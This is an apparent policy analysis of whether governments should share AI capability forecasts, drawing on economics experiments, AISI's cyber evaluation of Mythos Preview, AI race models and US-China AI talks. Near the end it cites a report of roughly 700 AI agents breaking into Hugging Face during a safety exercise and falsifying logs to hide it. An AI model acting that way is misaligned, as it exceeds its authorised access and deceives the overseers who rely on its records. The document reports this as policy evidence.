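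Definitions don't explain the whole gap, though. The AI Futures Project also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone seems about as demanding as the institute's, but the central dates are roughly two decades apart. The rest of the gap is probably disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

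A definition can also be too easy to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure but think it means little for policy, because the question defines parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

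Two governments that exchanged only the dates 2027 and 2050 might wrongly think they disagreed about N4. A narrow forecast about network intrusion is more useful to a water regulator than either date, because N4 could break into a utility long before any model can do every office job. Officials can also check the narrow forecast sooner.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The accuracy a forecast needs depends on how a government will use it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models what would happen if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. It also assumes significant results in a study of how an attack might be carried out. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or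 $120 billion in damage a year. The paper describes the uncertainty as high.

Suppose a precaution would prevent a tenth of that damage. It would be worth $12 billion a year if the estimate is right, and $1.2 billion if the estimate is ten times too high. A precaution that costs $500 million a year is worthwhile either way, so governments could share even this rough estimate and act on it. One that costs $5 billion is worthwhile only if the estimate is about right, which nobody can yet show.

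The sceptics give similar advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development partly because these fail that test. But a government should also ask whether its policies would be enough if the risk were high. Modest precautions might not be, and sceptics can't dismiss that problem unless they can rule out a high estimate.

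The cost of an error in a capability forecast depends on whether the date is too early or too late. Suppose a water utility loses 1 million for each month it finishes its work too early, because it replaced equipment that was still safe, and 9 million in expected damage for each month it finishes too late. It should aim to finish when there is a 10% chance that the capability has already arrived. At that point, waiting another month has a 90% chance of saving 1 million and a 10% chance of costing 9 million, so the expected gain and loss are equal. A utility that would lose 3 million a month from either error should aim for the date with a 50% chance.

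### What to send besides the number

Norrland's forecast gives only one point, a 60% chance by October, so neither utility can find its best date. Suppose Norrland adds that the chance is 10% by June and 50% by September. Both utilities need seven months at the normal pace and start in January, so they finish in August. The first now knows that August is too late and that paying for faster work may be worthwhile, while the second knows it has a month to spare. A gang would learn very little from the extra dates about which model to steal.

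Forecasters should also state their assumptions, so that recipients can tell when a forecast no longer holds. The NCSC did this in January 2024, when it wrote that its assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI and that readers should keep this assumption under review. Stating growth rates helps for the same reason. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to four, the implied growth over a year rose from about 2.8-fold to eightfold. A government that knew which rate a forecast assumed could correct the forecast on its own.

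Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available about an AI catastrophe, but reminds policymakers that they can ask for more than a probability. This advice is useful for rare harms. A ministry might tell its partners which two or three assumptions would change its water-outage estimate most, so that they could check those assumptions, instead of defending an estimate of 2% against one of 1%.

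Evidence can narrow disagreements that remain when forecasters share only their estimates. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range became much narrower after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. Some forecasters may simply have moved towards the group, so the new estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, but they do take account of a real experiment.

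The evidence behind a misuse estimate is often the part a government least wants to share. Old forecasts are easier to share. Once open-weight models have caught up with N4 and the utilities have replaced their equipment, Britain could show its partners what it had predicted about N4, when it had changed its mind and how accurate the predictions were. This record would help them judge Britain's next warning.

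## Do shared estimates change what governments do?

An accurate forecast helps other governments only if they act on it. Thurnherr expected shared estimates to bring governments closer to agreement about the risk, and advocates hope this agreement will lead to joint action. But a minister can come to believe that N4 is dangerous and still leave the budget unchanged, or order new defences for reasons unrelated to a foreign estimate. It is hard to run an experiment that gives only some governments a forecast, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from laboratory games, an AI model that alarmed several governments in April 2026, and climate policy.

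### A game with a shared loss

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied whether groups would pay to avoid a disaster that would hit all their members. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten and were not told that it was about climate change.

Each player had €11 to spend and could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each of the ten players received €0.05 for every chip contributed by anyone in the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, the danger line, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

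Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. When a number was uncertain, players knew only its range, and a computerised wheel picked the value after they contributed.

| Version | Danger line (chips) | Loss per player | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
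| Line uncertain | 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed when both numbers were known, one player contributed far less than promised. When only the line was uncertain, players generally contributed less than they had pledged. They proposed higher targets than when they knew the line (166 chips on average, against 152) and pledged nearly 16 chips each, but contributed fewer than eight.

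### Why an uncertain line is worse than an uncertain loss

Suppose the line is at 150 chips and nine players contribute 15 each. The tenth player can reach the line by contributing another 15, which cost €6 and return €0.75. The player therefore pays €5.25 to avoid losing €15. Contributing still makes sense if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, because even €10 is more than €5.25.

If the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The player who buys the chip gains €0.15 from the lower risk and gets €0.05 back, but an expensive chip costs €1. All ten players together gain €2 from it. The group would therefore do best to contribute 200 chips, but each player would do better to let the others buy the expensive ones.

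Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow the range must be for cooperation to hold. If everyone contributes enough to reach the top of the range, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after giving up the €0.05 return. Holding it back also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range. Players should keep contributing only if

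15 ÷ width ≥ 0.95, so the width can be at most about 15.8 chips.

They tested this with 500 students. The results for the narrowest and widest cases match those from 2012, so the data probably come from the same groups.

| Danger line (chips) | Expected loss from holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
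| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 (140–160) made players more honest about their contributions, but every group suffered the loss.

### What a forecast would have to tell governments

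To apply this to AI, suppose ten countries' water utilities use the same control software. N4 will be able to break into it unless programmers repair enough flaws by October. If they don't, each country loses 100 million. Each repair costs 8 million, and each government is asked to pay for three.

If the governments know that exactly 30 repairs are needed, each pays 24 million for its three repairs to avoid losing 100 million. If they know only that the number is between 11 and 30, with each number equally likely, a government has a reason to skip its repairs. Skipping them saves 24 million and raises the chance of the loss by 15 percentage points, which costs the government only 15 million in expectation. If the number is between 21 and 30, skipping them costs 30 million in expectation, so the government pays.

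Norrland's forecast of a 60% chance by October doesn't tell the governments how many repairs are enough. The ministry's misuse estimate tells them more about the likely damage, but in the games uncertainty about the damage did little harm. An evaluation result might be more useful, because once N4 exists, an institute can run it against partly repaired software and see how many repairs it takes to keep it out. That could narrow the range of repairs that might be needed enough to change a government's decision, though the result might come too late for anyone to finish the repairs. Barrett and Dannenberg raised a similar problem with climate tipping points, where warnings can arrive when there is little time left to act.

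Much of the preparation for N4 needs no cooperation. A country that replaces its own remote-login equipment gets most of the benefit, whatever its neighbours do. The games are more relevant to shared software and to limits on training dangerous models, where one country bears the burden and others benefit.

The games also did not test the sharing of estimates. Every player in a group had the same information, so nobody with a 5% estimate met someone with a 40% estimate. Even in the versions with an uncertain loss, players knew that missing the line would cost them at least €10. Governments disagree about whether an AI disaster will happen at all, and a shared estimate might help more with that disagreement than the games suggest.

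Students who play once for a few euros may be a poor guide to how governments behave. Governments negotiate for years, see what others have done and can reward or punish them, which could help them cooperate where the students failed. But cooperation could also be harder for governments, because the ten players were in identical positions, whereas the few countries with leading AI developers would bear most of the burden of restricting them.

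### What AISI found in Mythos Preview

The best AI case so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests six days later. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished a 32-step simulated attack three times in ten and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

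The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which includes systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test didn't show how well it could attack the industrial systems. A water regulator would have learned that an attack on a poorly protected office network was now plausible, but very little about whether the model could disrupt the pumps.

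AISI's tests mattered partly because outsiders doubted Anthropic's account. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the founder of a security company showed that eight much smaller models could find a flaw Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. AISI gave governments evidence independent of the company selling the model. But it tested the model on hacking puzzles and simulated networks, so it did not check the flaws Anthropic said Mythos had found in real software.

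### What changed in Britain

The link from finding to action is clearest in Britain. On 15 April, two ministers cited the tests in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, get certified under a government scheme for basic security and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. They acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against ordinary attacks.

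Six days later, the communications regulator Ofcom sent operators of essential services a letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). Ofcom cited AISI's evaluation, told the operators to assess the risks from frontier models and take suitable action, and said it would check on their progress. AISI's finding gave Ofcom a reason to press companies sooner, but Ofcom relied on the operators' existing legal duties and guidance and did not change the rules.

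Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, praised the speed of the response but thought it lacked the crucial power to enforce rules on AI developers. Britain could more easily tell a telephone company to protect itself against Mythos than tell Anthropic how to release the model.

British officials described the finding inconsistently. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos "substantially" more capable than the models AISI had assessed before, while Black wrote "incrementally". CEPA, an American think tank, later reported that AISI had warned Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", a claim that went well beyond AISI's conclusion.

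The forecast behind the ministers' letter also changed when it was repeated. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether Mythos marked a faster trend or a single jump. But Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, said on 28 April that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, without limiting the claim to cyber, and extrapolated that by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what took software engineers weeks. Governments that receive the same estimate can still form different beliefs if officials leave out its qualifications.

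### What other governments wanted from Britain

Sandle of Reuters quoted Kendall, the minister, as saying that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work. Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as examples of "middle powers" that Britain would work with on AI security. The main new offer was to publish best practice on evaluating models at the Network's July meeting and to share research and experience. Kendall also pointed to existing partnerships with all three countries, but only the Canadian one explicitly included joint work on AI security.

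Britain offered to teach other governments how to test models, but Kendall did not offer them AISI's forecasts or access to Mythos, which only Anthropic could grant. The guidance that the Network completed in July did not explain how to interpret test results.

Germany went furthest in copying the British approach. By 11 April, two days before AISI published, its cyber agency was already in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The government later decided to create its own institute, and dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reported that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted it to follow the British model, quickly testing models such as Mythos and advising the government. Britain and Germany also agreed to share best practice on evaluation, including what advanced AI means for cyber security,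 according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce.

The German institute will have no regulatory role, according to LawAI. It may therefore find a danger that nobody is obliged to deal with. Tech Policy Press argued that Germany must decide which authority can demand action when the institute's researchers find a serious threat.

Canada's reaction was calmer. On 14 April, the day after AISI published, AI minister Evan Solomon met Anthropic executives and told The Logic (2026) that he remained confident in the government's defences after the meeting. In June, Canada joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems (Global News, 2026). Joining was a change in policy, but Canada got its access from Anthropic, not Britain. Many European governments and companies wanted the same access but still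 lacked it in mid-May (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

Australia's agreement with Britain comes closest to forecast sharing. Under a memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published on 25 May, the two countries aim to share information on "emerging AI capabilities and risks", which is broad enough to cover forecasts. The UK government (2026) cited new AISI research on cyber attacks as evidence of the urgency. Australia was already setting up an institute, though, and AISI's chief technology officer had visited its leaders the year before, according to The Star. Mythos may have sped up the agreement, but Australia might well have signed it anyway.

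### Did the American agreements follow from AISI's finding?

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. The timing suggests the agreements were a reaction to Mythos. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (2026) reported that they came as American officials grew alarmed by the model's hacking abilities.

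But the Trump administration had promised in July 2025 to work with companies on such tests, and CAISI's predecessor had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes the new agreements as an expansion of that work and doesn't mention Mythos or AISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of its own.

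American officials also had earlier sources of information about Mythos. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, before it announced the model, and gave the National Security Agency access to it, according to The Next Web. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had summoned the heads of large banks before AISI published anything. Mythos therefore probably contributed to the agreements, but there is no public evidence that they depended on the British finding.

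| Government | Sign of belief | Change in policy | Role of AISI's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | ministers warned of a faster-growing threat | officials pressed companies to use existing protections | direct, since officials cited it |
| Germany | cyber agency alarmed by 11 April | new institute | AISI was the model, but the alarm came first |
| Canada | minister confident in existing defences | joined Anthropic's programme in June | unclear |
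| Australia | agreed to share information on emerging risks | agreement with Britain | possible, but its institute was already planned |
| United States | officials alarmed by Mythos | more testing before release | unclear, since officials had their own sources |

Officials who agreed that Mythos was dangerous did not all want more sharing. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that provides for the American government to examine some new models before any other "trusted partner". Which models the order covers depends on a classified threshold, which, as RUSI pointed out, other governments can't see. AISI's success with Mythos Preview did not guarantee it early access to later models, and it was left out of testing for Mythos 5.1.

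This is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because AISI tested a finished model. An official who doubts a forecast can wait to see whether it comes true, but a model that has just taken over a simulated network is harder to dismiss. AISI published its eight-month doubling estimate in December 2025, but the ministers' letter, Ofcom's letter and the German plan to test models like Mythos all came after that model appeared. The earlier estimate may have prepared officials to take Mythos seriously, but it doesn't seem to have prompted these steps by itself. A forecast would probably have moved governments less than the evaluation did, even though it would have given them more time.

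### Agreement on science without agreement on action

The International AI Safety Report does not commit its government advisers to any policy, so a country can accept every finding and do nothing. Kendall, Jarvis, Black and NIST all explained their decisions in April and May without citing it. This is unsurprising, because an annual review cannot assess a model within a week. Its influence may be slower and harder to see. For example, it may have made officials more willing to believe AISI.

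A citation in a law would also be weak evidence of influence, since officials often cite a respected report to support something they had already decided. The evidence would be stronger if a ministry had published a draft before reading the report, then changed the draft and gave the report's findings as the reason.

Climate policy offers a longer record, as governments have negotiated over emissions since adopting the UN climate convention in 1992. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they recognised a scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. But Barrett and Dannenberg noted in 2012 that governments' voluntary pledges virtually guaranteed they would miss that target.

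Even with a 2°C target, governments did not know where the real danger began. Barrett and Dannenberg cited one estimate that the critical concentration of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets was between 350 and 550 parts per million. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce such uncertainty to near zero. On this account, governments could agree on the science and each still have a reason to do too little. The games can't prove that this is why climate pledges fell short, because governments also disagreed about who should pay.

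The shared science may still have helped. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites earlier experiments in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain danger line than when there was none. In the 2012 game, groups that did not know where the line was still contributed 77 chips on average, although purely selfish players would have contributed none. That was too few to prevent the loss even if the line was at its lowest possible value. Partial effort could help more with water utilities, because each utility that replaces its equipment is safer even if others do not.

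Governments have had more success when a treaty changed what each stood to gain. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't join. If losing that trade costs a country more than it saves by staying out, it will want to join as long as others do. In the example with 11 to 30 repairs, a government gains 9 million by skipping its share, so a penalty of 10 million would be enough to make it pay. The other governments could impose this penalty by charging it more for the repaired software. Refusing to supply the software at all would be a harsher penalty, but would leave that country's utilities open to attack.

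## Does knowing a rival's capabilities slow a race or speed it up?

An ally that receives a forecast about N4 can use it to protect its water utilities. A rival can do that too, but it may also use the forecast to decide how fast to build its own model and how many safety tests to skip. So while the sender worries mostly about leaks when sharing with an ally, the danger in sharing with a rival may be how the rival itself reacts. A rival also has more reason to doubt the forecast, since the sender might gain by exaggerating or hiding its lead.

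Most of the theory comes from mathematical games that model what happens in a technology race when each side learns how capable the other is. The games don't deal with forecasts as such, but a forecast like Norrland's would reveal much of the same information.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

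A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on what the paper calls enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper compares three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. In each case it looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

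| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell that it is weak, and weak teams have the most reason to take risks. Knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the first row, but safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

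A government may therefore add to the danger just by forecasting its own progress, before it shares anything. But the game includes only accidents caused by the winner and leaves out other threats, such as ransomware gangs. A government would need to know about N4 to warn its water utilities.

### A wide gap and a narrow gap

For the first row of the table, suppose the leading country has a capability of 1 and its rival has either 0.2, a wide gap, or 0.8, a narrow one.

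If each country knows only its own capability, the leader has to guess its rival's. In equilibrium, a rival gives up half its capability for safety, so a leader with safety *s* beats any rival whose capability is below 2(1 − *s*). Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2, so the leader wins with probability 1 − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*), which is greatest when *s* is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50% whether the gap in capability is wide or narrow.

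If both countries know both capabilities, the rival will give up all safety, because at this level of enmity it has nothing to lose. Its score is then 0.2 or 0.8. The leader needs to keep only that much of its own score to stay in front, so it can trade the whole gap for safety. The chance of disaster is 20% with the wide gap and 80% with the narrow one.

If the two gaps are equally likely, disclosure makes some races safer and others more dangerous but leaves the average risk at 50%. The higher average in the table comes from stronger leaders. A leader with a capability of 1.8 would run a 10% risk if it knew only its own capability. If it also knew its rival's, its risk would average about 28%, because it would still cut safety in a close race but could not raise its safety above 1 in a lopsided one.

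### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from almost the same game, now between two states, but a higher score only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's *decisiveness*, *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score)).

With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 50% of the time if *m* is 0, 69% if *m* is 4 and 98% if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' game is the extreme case, in which any lead is enough to win.

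Applying this to the same two gaps, with *m* at 4 and both capabilities known, gives the last column below.

| Gap | Each knows its own, highest score wins | Both known, highest score wins | Both known, luck matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 48% |

Luck makes a race between closely matched states much safer and a race between states with a wide capability gap only slightly more dangerous. Closely matched states have less reason to sacrifice a little safety when doing so only slightly improves their chance of winning.

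Disclosure has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, the first effect was stronger when *m* was below 6, so disclosure was safer than private knowledge. When *m* was above 6, the second effect was stronger and disclosure was less safe.

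Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain, and the United States spent heavily to finish first. On this reasoning, rivals should disclose early in a race and be more careful near the end. This slightly favours sharing capability forecasts over sharing evaluation results, since forecasts come earlier.

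A forecast can also change how governments judge the decisiveness of the race. If Norrland's prediction convinces both sides that more computing power reliably produces a better model, each will see more to gain from cutting corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger in this way.

Their basic game also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they made the loser's safety matter too, the danger increased at high enmity, because each state bore the full burden of its own caution but shared the benefit. AI is probably closer to this version, since N4 and a Chinese competitor could both cause accidents, whichever came first.

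### The missile race and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | long-range missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | space race: high risk | nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, apparently hoping that the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give way. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the Americans sped up rather than giving way. By 1961, when they learned of the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But that proof would have revealed the weakness Khrushchev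 wanted to hide.

The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 was real proof of Soviet capability, and it sped up the race. The Americans learned that they were close behind, gave their own delayed satellite project priority and launched a satellite four months later.

These cases show how the theory could work, but they don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations. The missile race also fits the theory only partly. A country that learns it is ten times ahead should relax, yet the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

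### Catching a rival that breaks its word

In these games, each side chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a company's top speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its competitor's grows.

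The companies can race, or they can move only as fast as safety advances, which the paper calls pacing. If the risk is low, pacing can't last, because either company would do better by racing. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing can be stable, depending on which one the companies expect from each other. At high risk, pacing is stable, and a company can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

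The paper then assumes that a company's progress stays hidden until it releases a model. If safety advances at half of top speed, a company that secretly races for six months before its rival finds out gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If the rival finds out after one month, the lead is only two weeks. The rival never catches up, because it can only race at the same top speed afterwards.

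Pacing is therefore stable at intermediate risk only if the delay is short enough. At low risk it fails however short the delay is, and at high risk it can last with any delay. Shortening the delay doesn't guarantee restraint, because the companies could still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside companies to report progress before release.

A government could do something similar by sharing Norrland's forecast in January instead of letting its rival discover N4 in October. But the rival would have to believe that the forecast covered everything Norrland was building. A government that wanted to cheat would gain more from a false forecast of slow progress than from sharing nothing.

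### Why the games disagree

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | development teams | states | companies |
| Choice | safety, once | safety, once | speed, at any time |
| What a lead brings | certain victory | a better chance of victory | higher profits |
| What information reveals | how close the rival is | how close the rival is | whether the rival has sped up |
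| Effect of more openness | usually more dangerous at high enmity | safer unless small leads are decisive | makes restraint possible at intermediate risk |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because information has different uses in the games. In the first two, each side uses it to judge how hard it must compete, and neither can respond if the other cuts corners. In the third, each side can use it to punish a rival that breaks its word. A single statement of capability is closer to the information in the first two games, while regular reports that outsiders can check are closer to that in the third. A one-off forecast could therefore do harm in a situation where continuous monitoring would help.

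The players in the two models also want different things. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than its rival's success, so it has no reason to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies lose everything in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Those governments probably fear some accidents equally, but each would consider the other's victory worse than lost profit.

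Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies can see how far safety research has progressed. Governments have no comparable measure of where danger begins, and uncertainty about the danger threshold undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. So the two governments might need to agree on what counts as too dangerous before information about each other's speed could help much.

All three games leave out that learning about a rival can make a state more capable. In the example with the wide gap of 0.8, disclosure cut the risk from 50% to 20%. If the rival learned enough from the same document to shrink the gap to 0.5, the risk would return to 50%, and the leader would have given up part of its lead without reducing the risk.

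### What a rival could do with a forecast

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks of rivals working together on AI safety. Cooperation could make the most advanced AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival more than the country that shares, or expose secrets about other sensitive technology. It could also give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

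The paper doesn't assess forecasts separately, but its list applies to them reasonably well. Norrland's forecast could help a rival catch up if it showed which training methods were working, but the date alone would reveal less. The ministry's misuse estimate has a different problem, because analysts need to know how the utilities are built to predict how an attacker would get from the office network to the pumps. The paper gives a very similar example of information that a state may refuse to share with a rival. Britain could tell China that water utilities everywhere are at risk without saying which British ones would fail first.

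Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could most easily cooperate on methods for verifying claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and on common protocols, including definitions of an AI incident and reviews of published science. They thought joint evaluations and shared infrastructure were harder but still possible. Tests for dangerous abilities can reveal techniques for getting more out of a model, and they give a developer a target.

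Rivals have shared sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Two governments could limit forecasts similarly, for example by exchanging the dates when they expect AI to gain each ability on a fixed list, without naming any model or method.

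### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 but no others in the following two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start one again, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

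The United States and China gave details after their Washington summit in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

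Neither statement mentions forecasts. An exchange of views on risks could include forecasts and risk estimates, but the wording doesn't require either government to share any. The channel is narrower, since it carries alerts about incidents that have already happened, which arrive even later than evaluation results.

VOA asked specialists what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country without being told to. This has some precedent. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down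 a hospital.

Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

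If an N4 agent got into a Chinese water utility by accident, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack. The call would reveal something about N4, but China would probably have learned as much from its own investigation. The race games give little reason to object to a channel for such calls, because neither side would have to reveal in advance how close it is.

Expectations for November were a little broader. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would cover methods of measuring models but not predictions about them.

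Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

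| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: dialogue | views on risks and benefits | views on risks and benefits |
| September: channel | incidents | incidents |
| November: leaders' meeting | humans involved in military decisions | prevent security risks, keep AI under human control |
| Exchange of forecasts | not mentioned | not mentioned |

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. It is also unclear whether officials exchanged the testing practices Bessent had described.

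### Confidence or exposure

Supporters of the dialogue mostly make modest claims for it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reported. But he also thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the easiest place to begin was a conversation about how each country views the risks. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

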